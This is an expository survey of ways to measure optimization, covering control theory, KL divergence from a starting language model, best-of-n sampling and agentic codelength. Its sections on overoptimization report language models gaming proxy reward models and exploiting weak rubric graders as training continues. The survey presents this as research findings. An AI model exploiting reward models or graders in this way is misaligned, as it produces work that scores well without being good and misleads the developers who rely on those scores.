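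Bostock also tried estimating each model's optimization from the model's own predictions of the next number instead of the real rule. The estimates were about right for models trained on the six-outcome reward but too low for the others, especially those trained on the two-outcome reward. Bostock suspected that these models had seen rewarded outcomes so often that they expected them after any response, including a frozen one. Self-estimates of impact were even less accurate. Underestimates are more worrying than overestimates, because a developer who relied on them would think a model was steering less than it was.

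### What a controller has to know

A model can get a positive score only if its responses depend on the history. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, published in 2000, proved a general result about how much a controller gains from such dependence. Their measure is the fall in a system's entropy from before the controller acts to afterwards. They showed that

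entropy removed ≤ the most that a blind controller could remove + I(X; C)

A blind controller acts without observing the system. The *mutual information* I(X; C) is the amount by which knowing either the system's initial state X or the controller's state C reduces the entropy of the other.

In their simplest example, the system is a random bit, which the controller can either flip or leave alone. A blind controller can't reduce the entropy, since a flipped random bit is still random. A controller that sees the bit can always turn it into a zero, which removes one bit of entropy using one bit of information. The theorem also applies to chaotic systems, where small uncertainties grow at every step. If the uncertainty grows by at least λ bits per step whichever action the controller takes, the controller has to gather at least λ bits per step to stop the growth.

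Bostock instead compares two versions of the final state, but similar reasoning applies to the number game. If the product of the other fifteen factors is equally likely to leave any of the sixteen possible remainders, the score can't exceed the information that the model's number carries about the history. A model that scores 0.131 nats must therefore be using at least that much information, about 0.19 bits. Unlike a nonzero success rate, a positive score shows that the model uses the history, because a model that ignores the history can still succeed sometimes but can't score above zero.

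#### One observed bit

In 2023, Wentworth conjectured that observing n bits could add at most n bits of optimization. He measured optimization in yet another way, as how much an observer could learn from the outcome about a goal randomly assigned to the system, if the system used the best possible strategy.

Wentworth soon found a counterexample to his conjecture, building on suggestions from a commenter. In it, a channel can carry a million bits, but only if the sender includes the right 50-bit password. A sender who has to guess the password sends about a billionth of a bit on average. A sender who has seen it sends about a million bits, so observing 50 bits adds far more than 50 bits of optimization. dr s (2023) reached the same conclusion in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, that one bit of observation can allow "arbitrarily many" bits of optimization.

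This is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, as a small example shows. A coin is hidden next to a dial that points at random to one of 1,024 positions, so their joint entropy is 11 bits. A controller names a side of the coin and a dial position. If the side is right, the dial moves to that position. Otherwise, it stays put.

A controller that sees the coin can always send the dial to position zero. This leaves only the coin uncertain, so the controller has removed 10 bits of entropy. A blind controller that always names heads and position zero succeeds half the time, which leaves 6 bits and removes 5. Observing one bit therefore lets the sighted controller remove five more bits than the blind one. Bostock's measure also gives the sighted controller 5 bits, because freezing its responses would leave 6 bits of entropy instead of 1. Wentworth's measure gives the blind controller 5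 bits and the sighted controller 10.

The theorem still holds because its term for blind controllers covers every possible starting distribution, not only the actual one. If the coin were certain to show heads, a blind controller could remove all 10 bits of the dial's entropy. The theorem therefore sets the sighted controller's limit at 11 bits. Covering every distribution makes the theorem less useful for showing that a real controller has observed something, because a blind controller starting from a more favorable distribution might achieve even a large fall in entropy.

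The three measures stop agreeing if the controller can only send the dial to zero. The entropies and Bostock's score don't change, but Wentworth's score falls to about one bit, whether or not the controller sees the coin, because an observer can tell only whether the dial went to zero. Wentworth's score is higher when the controller can reach many different targets, an ability close to Flint's idea of retargetability. The other two measures are higher when the controller narrows down the outcome more, even if it could never have done anything else.

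A commenter on Wentworth's question thought passwords and locks were a special case, and that so little knowledge doesn't usually give someone so much control over the world. Another pointed out that Maxwell's equations take up few bits but make electronics possible. The reply was that the equations describe the laws of how the world changes, not its current state, and only information about the state counts as an observation here.

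Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, measured knowledge of the environment's laws instead. They considered environments with n states and m actions, in which every set of laws for moving between states is equally likely at first. They proved that seeing a deterministic policy that is optimal for some non-constant reward gives exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the laws. With eight states and two actions, that is eight bits.

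#### Certain failure

None of these entropy measures includes a preference ordering. Touchette and Lloyd acknowledged that control requires more than limiting entropy, which they treated only as a prerequisite. In 2026, a research fellow at Dovetail showed how the lack of a preference ordering can make their theorem useless for detecting knowledge. In the example, a person has to go out suitably dressed for weather that may be wet or dry. Staying at home whatever the weather guarantees failure, so it leaves no entropy in the outcome. Because this blind policy already removes as much entropy as possible, the theorem doesn't show that a person who almost always takes an umbrella on the right days knows anything about the weather.

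The fellow's alternative uses KL divergence to measure how close the outcomes are to a chosen goal distribution. It does give a positive lower bound on what the well-prepared person knows, but its formula needs an additional correction term. It also requires someone to specify the goal first, whereas Bostock had hoped to learn something about a model's goal from its score.

### Larger models

Bostock wanted to apply the measures to more complex systems but had no specific plans. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment since, with models of any size. The closest work on larger models is *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025), which estimates an agent's influence from records of its behaviour. *Empowerment* is the mutual information between an agent's actions and later states of the world, averaged here over the states the agent encounters. This is closer to Wentworth's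 measure than to Bostock's, because an agent scores highly if its choices lead to distinguishable results. The paper proposes empowerment as a proxy for an agent's capability when nobody has specified a task, whereas Bostock's comparison was meant to show which task a model had learned.

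## Optimization measured as distance from the starting language model

Developers of large language models routinely report the KL divergence between a tuned model and the model they started with, which serves as a measure of optimization. The starting model already answers questions tolerably well, and developers tune it against a *reward model*, a network trained on human ratings to predict which answers people prefer. Tuning makes some answers more likely and others less likely, and the KL divergence measures the size of this change. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* states that this divergence "measures how much optimization we have done".

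### A baseline that still exists

To score Deep Blue, or the friend driving to the airport, someone has to imagine what would have happened without them. With a tuned language model, researchers still have the model from before tuning, so they can sample any number of answers from it and compute the exact probability of each. To estimate the KL divergence between the two models, they sample answers from the tuned model, divide each answer's probability under the tuned model by its probability under the original, and average the logarithms of these ratios.

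Developers also have reason to watch this distance, because a reward model is most reliable on answers like those it learned from, which usually resemble the starting model's. Many developers therefore lower the reward as the policy's KL divergence from the starting model increases. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this penalty as discouraging the policy from making unlikely answers likelier.

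Researchers must still choose a baseline. The usual one has already been trained on human demonstrations, and measuring from an earlier stage of training would give a different distance. Whichever model they choose scores zero, however good its answers are.

An example in OpenAI's post connects the divergence to improbability. Someone draws answers from the starting model until one falls within a chosen set, and keeps that one. The divergence is then minus the logarithm of the set's probability under the starting model. If the set contains the best sixteenth of all answers, the divergence is ln 16, which is 2.77 nats or four bits. Yudkowsky's measure gives the same figure if the only two outcomes are an answer inside the set and an answer outside it.

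### The best of n answers

The simplest way to use a reward model requires no further training of the language model. *Best-of-n* draws n answers from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest score. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) described it as "effectively a mildly optimized policy", and gave its divergence from the starting model as

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n nats

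The formula follows from the rank of the chosen answer. Let an answer's rank u be the share of the starting model's answers that score lower. If each individual answer is very improbable, a random answer's rank is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n answers ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. Its rank therefore has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, the density of the Beta(n,1) distribution. The starting model's density is 1 everywhere, so the divergence is the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over best-of-n answers, or ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. The average of ln u is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

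Yudkowsky's measure assigns the same answer a score of −ln(1 − u) nats, because 1 − u is the baseline probability of doing at least as well. For random answers, these scores follow an exponential distribution with an average of one nat. The largest of n such scores averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n nats.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Yudkowsky's measure, average (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 2.08 |
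| 16 | 1.84 | 3.38 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 4.74 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 7.49 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 11.58 |

For n = 16, the two figures are 2.65 and 4.88 bits. Both columns grow roughly as ln n, and the gap between them settles at about 1.58 nats. Part of the gap arises because Yudkowsky's measure counts luck. Keeping the worst of 16 answers produces the same divergence as keeping the best, 1.84 nats, but the worst answer averages only 1/16 of a nat on Yudkowsky's measure.

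A commenter on LessWrong proposed the reverse calculation: assume that a system generated n options at random and picked the best, then use the option it picked to work out how likely each value of n is. If that option is at the 99th percentile, the best fit is n = 99.5, but the observation is less than 2.5 times as likely under that value as under n = 20 or n = 300, so a single result narrows n down very little. The commenter also suggested describing a system by how much it improves on the outputs of a simpler one. Developers do roughly this when they use the starting model as the baseline.

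#### When the formula is too high

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the best-of-n formula is in general only an upper bound on the divergence. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most double the probability of the better answer, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. When n is 16, Yudkowsky's measure also averages about 0.69 nats in this example, nearly equal to the true divergence.

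The formula is almost exact when n draws are unlikely to contain the same answer twice. For n = 1,000, this holds if every possible answer has a probability far below one in a million, which is possible when the answers are long paragraphs but not when they are just "yes" or "no".

### How much optimization is too much

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) investigated how far a developer can optimize against a reward model before the answers get worse. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model judged 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these judgments to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.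 All the models used the GPT-3 architecture, which developers have since replaced.

The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the proxy score continued to climb. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The fitted numbers α and β depend on the reward model. The use of the square root of the divergence comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which found that reward rises roughly in proportion to it. For a small change in a model, the reward grows in proportion to the change and the divergence grows with the square of the change, so the reward grows in proportion to the square root of the divergence.

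The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If quality peaked at 2 nats, optimizing to 8 nats would leave the answers no better than the starting model's. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it accurately predicted the gold score up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Predictions like this would make a measure of optimization informative. For best-of-n alone, however, the divergence is an increasing function of n, so they could have stated the same prediction in terms of n.

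The divergence at which quality began to decline depended on the size of the reward model. With reinforcement learning, α hardly varied with that size, but β fell as the reward model grew, so a developer could optimize further against a larger one. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, although the larger one started out better. OpenAI's post reports that in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

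The smooth curves are averages over many questions. One question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers by proxy score was a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado, and its proxy score was higher, at 0.90, but its gold score fell to −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. Even the gold model gave the pothole a higher score than the sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up doesn't capture the difference between the gold labels and what people actually want.

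Random errors in the proxy can't fully explain the decline. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in true quality, so quality rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. Gao and colleagues suspect that strong selection instead finds answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, a reward model may have learned that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

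#### Nats from different methods

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to make them worse. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is unsuitable for comparing the amount of optimization between methods, for two reasons. A model can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the divergence without raising either score. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence. OpenAI's post makes the same point, that "not all nats are equal".

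The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, though reinforcement learning still reached a higher peak gold score. The proxy score is a reasonable alternative within one experiment, but its values depend on the reward model.

Nats from successive rounds of training don't simply add up either, a problem that the attempt to derive a measure from axioms had left open. Some developers collect new ratings and retrain the reward model between rounds. To analyse this, Gao and colleagues assumed that the square roots of the rounds' divergences add, based on how the divergence grew in their experiments. Four rounds of 1 nat each would then end 16 nats from the starting model, with a gold score β·d·ln 4 higher than a single round covering the same distance would give.

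In these experiments, a penalty on KL divergence raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score, so it worked like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

### Newer work on overoptimization

The curve for reinforcement learning also fits results from methods that tune a model directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of the gold score. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic fit.

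*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) still treats KL divergence as "optimization effort" and proves a limit on how much it can improve a model's answers. If the quality of the starting model's answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a divergence of K nats can raise the average quality by at most σ√(2K). Two nats can therefore raise it by at most two standard deviations. Best-of-16 sampling with a perfect reward model gains 1.77 standard deviations, close to its limit of 1.92. The divergence thus sets a ceiling on improvement, although a model can diverge by the same number of nats and improve much less.

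The amount of data sets a second limit on the gain, which can't exceed roughly σ√(2 ln M) with M comparisons between answers. A developer who optimizes much beyond ln M nats therefore risks overoptimization for no benefit. The exact bound depends on how many of the compared answers are relevant to a given prompt. To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and best-of-n sampling with n up to 8,192. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score for each proxy. When the labels had no noise, the square root of ln M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in those scores. For the smallest proxy, ln M without the square root did almost as well, so the results support slow growth more strongly than they support the exact formula.

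Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, looked for the best stopping point, which they call the *hacking threshold*. Beyond it, the proxy score and the divergence continue to rise while true quality falls. Their method needs a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores to find the threshold. It relies on a theorem that quality has at most one turning point as n grows, whatever the true reward.

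That claim is too strong. Suppose answers are good if they rank between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the proxy score or above the 99.9th, and bad otherwise. The chance of getting a good answer then rises until n = 3, falls until about n = 45, and rises again. Averages over many questions may still typically have a single turning point, as Gao and colleagues found.

The quality a developer gets at a given divergence depends on where the reward model makes mistakes. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) varied the relationship between true and proxy rewards without changing the divergence. When the proxy was inaccurate among the highest-scoring answers, the win rate looked acceptable at a small divergence but collapsed at a larger one. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if very large errors in the reward are common enough, some policies can achieve an arbitrarily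 high reward despite a KL penalty, yet be no more useful than the starting model. The reward models they tested didn't appear to have such errors.

#### Other distances

Results like these have led some researchers to replace KL divergence with measures that are more sensitive to rare answers. *Chi-squared divergence* averages the factor by which each answer's probability has changed, rather than the logarithm of that factor, and subtracts one. For best-of-n, it grows roughly as n/2. Going from n = 16 to n = 60,000 increases the KL divergence from 1.84 to 10 nats but multiplies the chi-squared divergence by about 4,000.

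*Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), which extends the question to robots that plan by sampling possible movements, credits earlier work with showing that a chi-squared penalty provides guarantees that a KL penalty can't. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) analyses best-of-n in terms of how well the starting model covers good answers and how large the reward model's errors are, and finds that n has to be large, but not too large. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes another divergence, with which performance doesn't decline as n grows. Which distance a researcher should prefer therefore depends on the guarantee they want, and none of these papers offers a universal scale of optimization.

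Some recent experiments count training steps. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models on scores from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. In a medical test unlike the training data, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score rose to 72%. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that models exploited weak graders more as training went on. Stronger graders reduced the problem but didn't solve it. Graders using the rubric preferred the tuned model, while judges without a rubric preferred the starting model. The effect of a step depends on the training settings, so steps are even harder to compare between experiments than nats.

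*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) also uses the divergence, in a theoretical argument. It defines "optimization pressure" as the weight an agent gives a proxy reward relative to a KL penalty, which keeps the agent near policies chosen without knowledge of its environment or the designer's wishes. Under the paper's conditions, a fully capable agent without the penalty causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information. With some suitable proxy and limited pressure, the agent does better than the uninformed policies, but the paper doesn't calculate a safe amount of pressure for any real system.

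### Change that serves no goal

The papers don't suggest that this use of KL divergence came from Yudkowsky or the writers who followed him. Gao and colleagues credit the best-of-n formula to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* and use the phrase "optimization power" without defining it. They do cite Garrabrant, but for a classification of the ways Goodhart's law can operate. OpenAI's example probably resembles Yudkowsky's formula because both use the same mathematics of improbability.

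KL divergence doesn't use a preference ordering, so it also counts changes that nobody wanted. Suppose the starting model opens one answer in a hundred with "Certainly", and tuning makes it open every answer that way and changes nothing else. This adds ln 100, or 4.6 nats, which is more than the divergence of best-of-64. Someone who saw only these two numbers would conclude that the polite opening had required more optimization.

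Garrabrant's idea of counting only the smallest change that would have done as well could exclude this waste from the measurement. If quality is normally distributed and the reward model is perfect, a change of 1.56 nats can match the average gain of best-of-16, so about 0.28 of best-of-16's 1.84 nats are unnecessary. The "Certainly" model would score zero if nobody cared how answers began. But this calculation requires true quality scores, and developers use reward models so that they don't have to collect those scores.

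A small divergence doesn't rule out a dangerous change either, because the reported figure is usually an average over prompts. Suppose tuning raises the probability of a harmful answer from one in a thousand to almost 1, but only on one prompt in 10,000. The divergence on that prompt is about 6.9 nats, but it adds only about 0.0007 nats to the average.

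## Improbability and cost measures applied to GPT-5 and tool-using agents

*Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (Chattopadhyay, 2026) counts only shifts of probability towards results that are both rare and valid, whereas KL divergence counts every change. A result is rare if it is improbable under a passive baseline, such as a gas that nobody interferes with. Validity depends on the task. For example, a sentence may have to make sense, and a program may have to pass its tests.

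If V is the set of rare valid results, the score, called *rare-valid lift*, is

lift = (P(V) − P₀(V)) / P₀(V)

where P(V) is the probability of V with the system at work and P₀(V) is its baseline probability. A passive system scores zero. If the baseline reaches V once in 1,024 tries and the system reaches it half the time, the lift is 511.

Adding one and taking the logarithm gives log₂(P(V)/P₀(V)), which is 9 bits in this example. A system that always succeeded would score 10 bits, which equals its optimization power if outcomes have only two ranks, inside V and outside it. The measures differ for systems that sometimes fail. Yudkowsky's measure averages 5 bits in the example, because half the runs score 10 bits and the other half score zero. The smallest KL divergence from the baseline that allows a 50% success rate is about 4 bits, by the same formula that gave the expected scores of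 Bostock's transformers.

Despite this similarity, Chattopadhyay cites neither Yudkowsky nor the later work on optimization power. The paper compares lift with other definitions of intelligence, such as Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's, which is based on the average reward an agent would earn across all computable environments.

The general definition fills V with the least probable valid results until their total baseline probability reaches a chosen level. Suppose squares 7 and 8 of the track are both valid, with baseline probabilities of 20% and 1%, and the chosen level is 1%. V then contains only square 8, so a device that always delivers square 7 gets a lift of −1, the lowest possible, even though square 7 is just as valid.

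Chattopadhyay also proves, under one assumption, that a high lift requires a good internal model. The lift can't exceed (a − 1) × Φ, where Φ is the share of V that the system's model identifies, and a is the largest factor by which the system can raise the probability of a result it has identified. With a = 100 and Φ = 1/2, the limit is 49.5. The assumption is that the system never raises the probability of a rare valid result that its model missed. A bottle cap breaks this assumption because it has no model, yet it makes the water far more likely to still be there in a year. A high lift is therefore evidence of an internal model only if someone has already ruled out such cases.

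The paper places several systems on one scale. Converted to bits, the scores are as follows.

| System | Score (bits) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Passive matter | 0 | True by definition |
| Simple controller | 1 to 6.6 | Assumes that it makes its target 2 to 100 times likelier |
| Controller that acts in 7 to 10 stages | 7 to 10 | Assumes that each stage doubles the probability |
| GPT-5 | 45.8 | Estimate from the statistics of its prose |
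| Expert human writer | 48.8 | Assumes that every sentence is excellent |
| Maxwell's demon | About 10,450 | Calculation for a chosen fall in entropy |

Maxwell's demon is an imaginary being that sorts fast molecules from slow ones. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the only specific real system in the table.

### The GPT-5 estimate

The calculation starts from an estimate by Max Louwerse that there are about 5 × 10²¹ interpretable English sentences of roughly 3 to 20 words. Chattopadhyay estimates that 10⁷ of these are excellent by multiplying 2,000 great books by 5,000 sentences per book. A baseline that picks interpretable sentences at random would then produce an excellent one with probability 2 × 10⁻¹⁵.

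Chattopadhyay assumes that an expert human who sets out to write excellent sentences always succeeds. The human score is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of the two estimates, log₂(5 × 10²¹ / 10⁷), or 48.8 bits. If the baseline were 100 random letters and spaces instead of a random interpretable sentence, the same writer would score about 452 bits.

Calculating GPT-5's score also requires the probability that it writes an excellent sentence. Chattopadhyay infers this from *entropy rates*, which measure how unpredictable each character is, given the ones before it. The average was 0.77 bits per character for 4,341 books from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books, and 0.74 for 197 long pieces of prose by GPT-5. A source with an entropy rate of H produces roughly 2^(100H) typical texts of 100 characters, so GPT-5 has about 2⁷⁴ and the human writers have about 2⁷⁷. Chattopadhyay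 uses the ratio, 1/8, as GPT-5's success rate relative to the expert's. GPT-5's score is therefore three bits lower than the expert's, at 45.8.

The whole gap between GPT-5 and the human is thus 100 × (0.77 − 0.74), or 3 bits. With the same entropy rates, the gap would be 0.6 bits for 20 characters and 30 bits for 1,000. GPT-5's implied success rate would fall from one in eight at 100 characters to about one in a billion at 1,000. Chattopadhyay acknowledges that longer texts would lower GPT-5's score. He also includes a correction term for the errors in this approximation, but sets it to zero because its size is unknown.

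Nobody counted how many of GPT-5's sentences were excellent. Entropy is a poor substitute for that count, as the paper explains in another context. Making a language model's choices more random raises the entropy of its text but eventually makes it incoherent. Random typing on 27 keys has an entropy rate of about 4.75 bits per character, so under the formula it would be 2³⁹⁸ times as likely as the expert to produce an excellent sentence.

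The books' scores vary far more than their average differs from GPT-5's, with a standard deviation of 0.12 bits per character. A book one standard deviation below the human average would score 12 bits less than the average book and 9 bits less than GPT-5. Read as a probability, that 9-bit gap would imply that the book's author was hundreds of times less likely than GPT-5 to write a good sentence, which is implausible.

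Human judges could have measured GPT-5's success rate by grading a sample of its sentences, but the result would hardly have changed the score. A model that wrote one excellent sentence in a thousand would still get 38.9 bits, about four fifths of the expert's score. Nearly all of the score comes from the two estimates of how many sentences exist, which are the same for every writer.

### Bits saved by a tool

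In *Agentic System as Compressor*, Qin and Zhang (2026) compare an AI system with the same system missing one of its parts, a baseline that researchers can run. They imagine a sender who has to communicate a target, such as a chess move or a protein, to a receiver who has the same language model and tools. The more the model and tools reveal about the target, the shorter the message can be. The message's length in bits is the *agentic codelength*, and a tool's value is the average number of bits it saves.

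They use two kinds of code. *Arithmetic coding* encodes one exact target, and each piece takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gives it. *Seed coding* is for tasks where many outputs are acceptable. A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices a model makes while writing. The sender tries up to N seeds and, if one leads to an acceptable output, sends its number, which takes log₂ N bits (five bits for 32 seeds). If no seed works, the sender uses arithmetic coding instead. One extra bit indicates which code was used.

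In arithmetic coding, a tool that raises the probability of the target from p₀ to p saves log₂(p/p₀) bits. This equals Chattopadhyay's lift in bits, except that researchers can read both probabilities directly from the system.

| Component | Bits without it | Bits with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that reverses backward text (per byte) | 2.877 | 0.742 | 2.135 |
| List of legal chess moves (per move) | 9.828 | 6.545 | 3.283 |
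| Related proteins as templates (per sequence) | 200.65 | 116.80 | 83.85 |
| Feedback from a protein checker (per sequence) | 402.99 | 27.58 | 375.41 |
| Relevant documents (per answer) | 24.46 | 6.17 | 18.29 |

For the chess experiment, Qin and Zhang took 100 games with 6,005 moves from the website Lichess and had a small language model predict each move as text. The model gave much of its probability to continuations that weren't legal moves. With a list of the legal moves, the sender and receiver can both discard the illegal continuations and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. The saving of 3.283 bits means the legal moves had typically received about a tenth of the model's probability.

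The remaining 6.545 bits are enough to pick out one of 93 equally likely moves, but a chess position usually has only 30 or 40 legal moves. Someone with the list of legal moves and no language model could identify the move with about five bits. So the list helps this model a great deal, but the model's predictions make the complete system worse than the list alone. The score also measures how well the system predicts what the players did, which is different from choosing good moves.

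#### When success rates are too coarse

The first protein experiment used 100 real sequences from two families. Qin and Zhang hid about 30% of the amino acids in each sequence and had ESM2, a model trained on proteins, predict them from the rest. They then let the system use a related protein as a template. The average code length fell from 200.65 to 143.83 bits when the system gave the template a fixed reliability, and to 116.80 bits when it estimated the reliability from the visible amino acids. With the estimated reliability, the template shortened the code for 71 sequences and lengthened it for 24.

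A success rate for complete sequences would have missed this improvement, because both systems would fail in any feasible number of attempts. A code of 200.65 bits corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰ of guessing every hidden amino acid correctly, and a code of 116.80 bits to about 10⁻³⁵. However, the share of individual amino acids predicted correctly would probably have revealed some of the improvement without calculating code lengths.

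Qin and Zhang argue that raising a success probability from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰ is extremely valuable even though both look like zero. The value depends on how the system will be used. If a reliable checker exists and the system can make many attempts, a success probability of 2⁻¹⁰ gives it about a 62% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand attempts, while 2⁻¹⁰⁰ gives it almost none. Best-of-n works well in this situation. If the system gets only one attempt, the 90-bit improvement makes almost no difference to the result.

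Bits can also distinguish systems that always succeed. In another experiment, the sender compressed 64 short children's stories into summaries, from which the receiver's model had to regenerate the plot. Another language model judged whether the regenerated plot kept the characters, events, conflict and ending. The sender could convey 64.1% of the stories when it tried one summary for each, and all of them when it tried eight. The average code still fell from 175.3 bits with eight tries to 127.5 with 64, because the longer search found shorter summaries. A stricter judge made the codes longer, so the number of bits is hard to interpret without knowing the judge's standard.

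The experiment with documents may be the most useful for developers. A small model answered 100 questions with relevant documents, irrelevant ones, a mixture or none. Relevant documents shortened the code for the correct answer on every question. Irrelevant documents shortened it on 76 questions and lengthened it on 24, by as much as 11.6 bits. A developer can use these changes to see how much each document helped or hurt, even if the model's final answer stayed the same. The code length depends on the exact wording of the reference answer, so a model that assigns a higher probability to a different correct wording gets a worse score.

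#### A success rate in disguise

The largest saving in the table, 375.41 bits, comes from the second protein experiment and is less informative than it looks. The checker accepted any candidate that had a suitable length, contained the characteristic motifs of the right family, and was assigned to that family by a standard search program, so the system didn't have to reproduce the exact target. One version of the system mutated relatives of the target and tried up to 32 candidates. The other started with the same candidates, but when one lacked a motif, the checker reported which motif was missing and the system could make up to two rounds of repairs.

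Feedback raised the success rate from 68% to 98%. A success takes only a few bits because the sender just identifies the seed, but after a failure the sender has to spell out the whole protein. Feedback prevented 30 failures per 100 sequences, so the average saving of 375.41 bits per sequence is about 1,250 bits for each prevented failure. That is enough to spell out almost 290 amino acids, with 20 equally likely choices for each.

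The feedback shortened the code for 48 sequences and lengthened none. Thirty of these sequences went from failure to success, and the codes for the other 18 can have shrunk by only a few bits each. Nearly all of the 375-bit saving therefore comes from the 30-point rise in the success rate, multiplied by the number of bits needed to write out a protein. If the proteins were twice as long and the success rates stayed the same, the saving would roughly double.

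### Work saved over blind search

Agentic codelength needs a limit on the receiver's computation. If a task comes with a public test, a receiver with unlimited time can try every seed until an output passes. It needs no message, so the codelength would be zero, as Qin and Zhang point out. The old objection about exhaustive search therefore applies here too.

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, include the cost of the search in the score itself. They want to compare intelligence across living things, including those without brains, and define an organism's *search efficiency* as

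K = log₁₀(cost of a blind search / cost of the organism's search)

The cost can be time or energy, and each unit of K is a tenfold difference in cost, or about 3.32 bits. Exhaustive search, which tries every option in order, takes on average half as long as guessing at random with repeats, so its K is only about 0.3.

Chis-Ciure and Levin's first example is *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that follows chemical traces to food and covers 100 micrometres in about 100 seconds. They estimate that a random walk would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds, based on experiments on how the cells wander without a trace to follow. The amoeba is therefore 150 to 200 times faster, which gives a K of about 2.2, or 7.2 to 7.6 bits. Another common formula for the random walk halves its estimated time, which lowers K by one bit. These figures rest on observations of real cells, but K adds no information beyond the speed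 ratio.

The second example is more dramatic but depends much more on assumptions. Barium chloride destroys the heads of most planarian flatworms within three days, but over 37 days the worms grow new heads that tolerate it. About 2,700 gene transcripts differ in activity in the new heads. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires one particular combination of ten of them, out of 5.6 × 10²⁷ possible combinations. If 100,000 stem cells each tried one combination every 30 hours, they would need about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds to try them all. Comparing this with the actual 37 days gives a K of about 21, or 70 bits.

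Chis-Ciure and Levin describe a K of 21 as a minimum, partly because many more genes might have been candidates. But other assumptions raise it. If tolerance needed only five genes, the same calculation would give a K of 8.6. If a million different combinations of ten genes worked equally well, K would fall by about six. The number of combinations that would work is unknown, and nobody observed the worms trying them one by one. Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that K is only as good as its model of blind search, and see an advantage in having to state that model openly.

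Counting the resources a method uses deals with exhaustive search but doesn't answer Toby Ord's objection that an easy task can outscore a hard one. The subtraction problem in Armstrong's discussion has an answer with 100 binary digits. Blind guessing needs about 2¹⁰⁰ tries, while ordinary subtraction needs around 100 steps. If a guess and a step count equally, subtraction has a K of about 28, well above the flatworm's 21. Almost any method that avoids guessing will score highly when the space of possible answers is enormous.

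### What the same money buys from people

Blind search is a poor benchmark for an AI system that a company might use instead of its engineers. In 2024 METR, which tests the abilities of AI agents, compared agents with human experts on AI research tasks. The agents did better when both had two hours, but the experts did better than the best agent when both had eight. The agents submitted new solutions over ten times faster than the experts.

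In July 2026 METR turned this kind of crossing into a measure called the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value at smaller budgets, and the person is better value at larger ones. The agent's costs include model fees and computing for experiments. The measure addresses the complaint that a score in bits leaves out time and effort, and it requires neither a list of possible outcomes nor their probabilities. Because the baseline is what people can do, using the measure requires finding out what their work costs.

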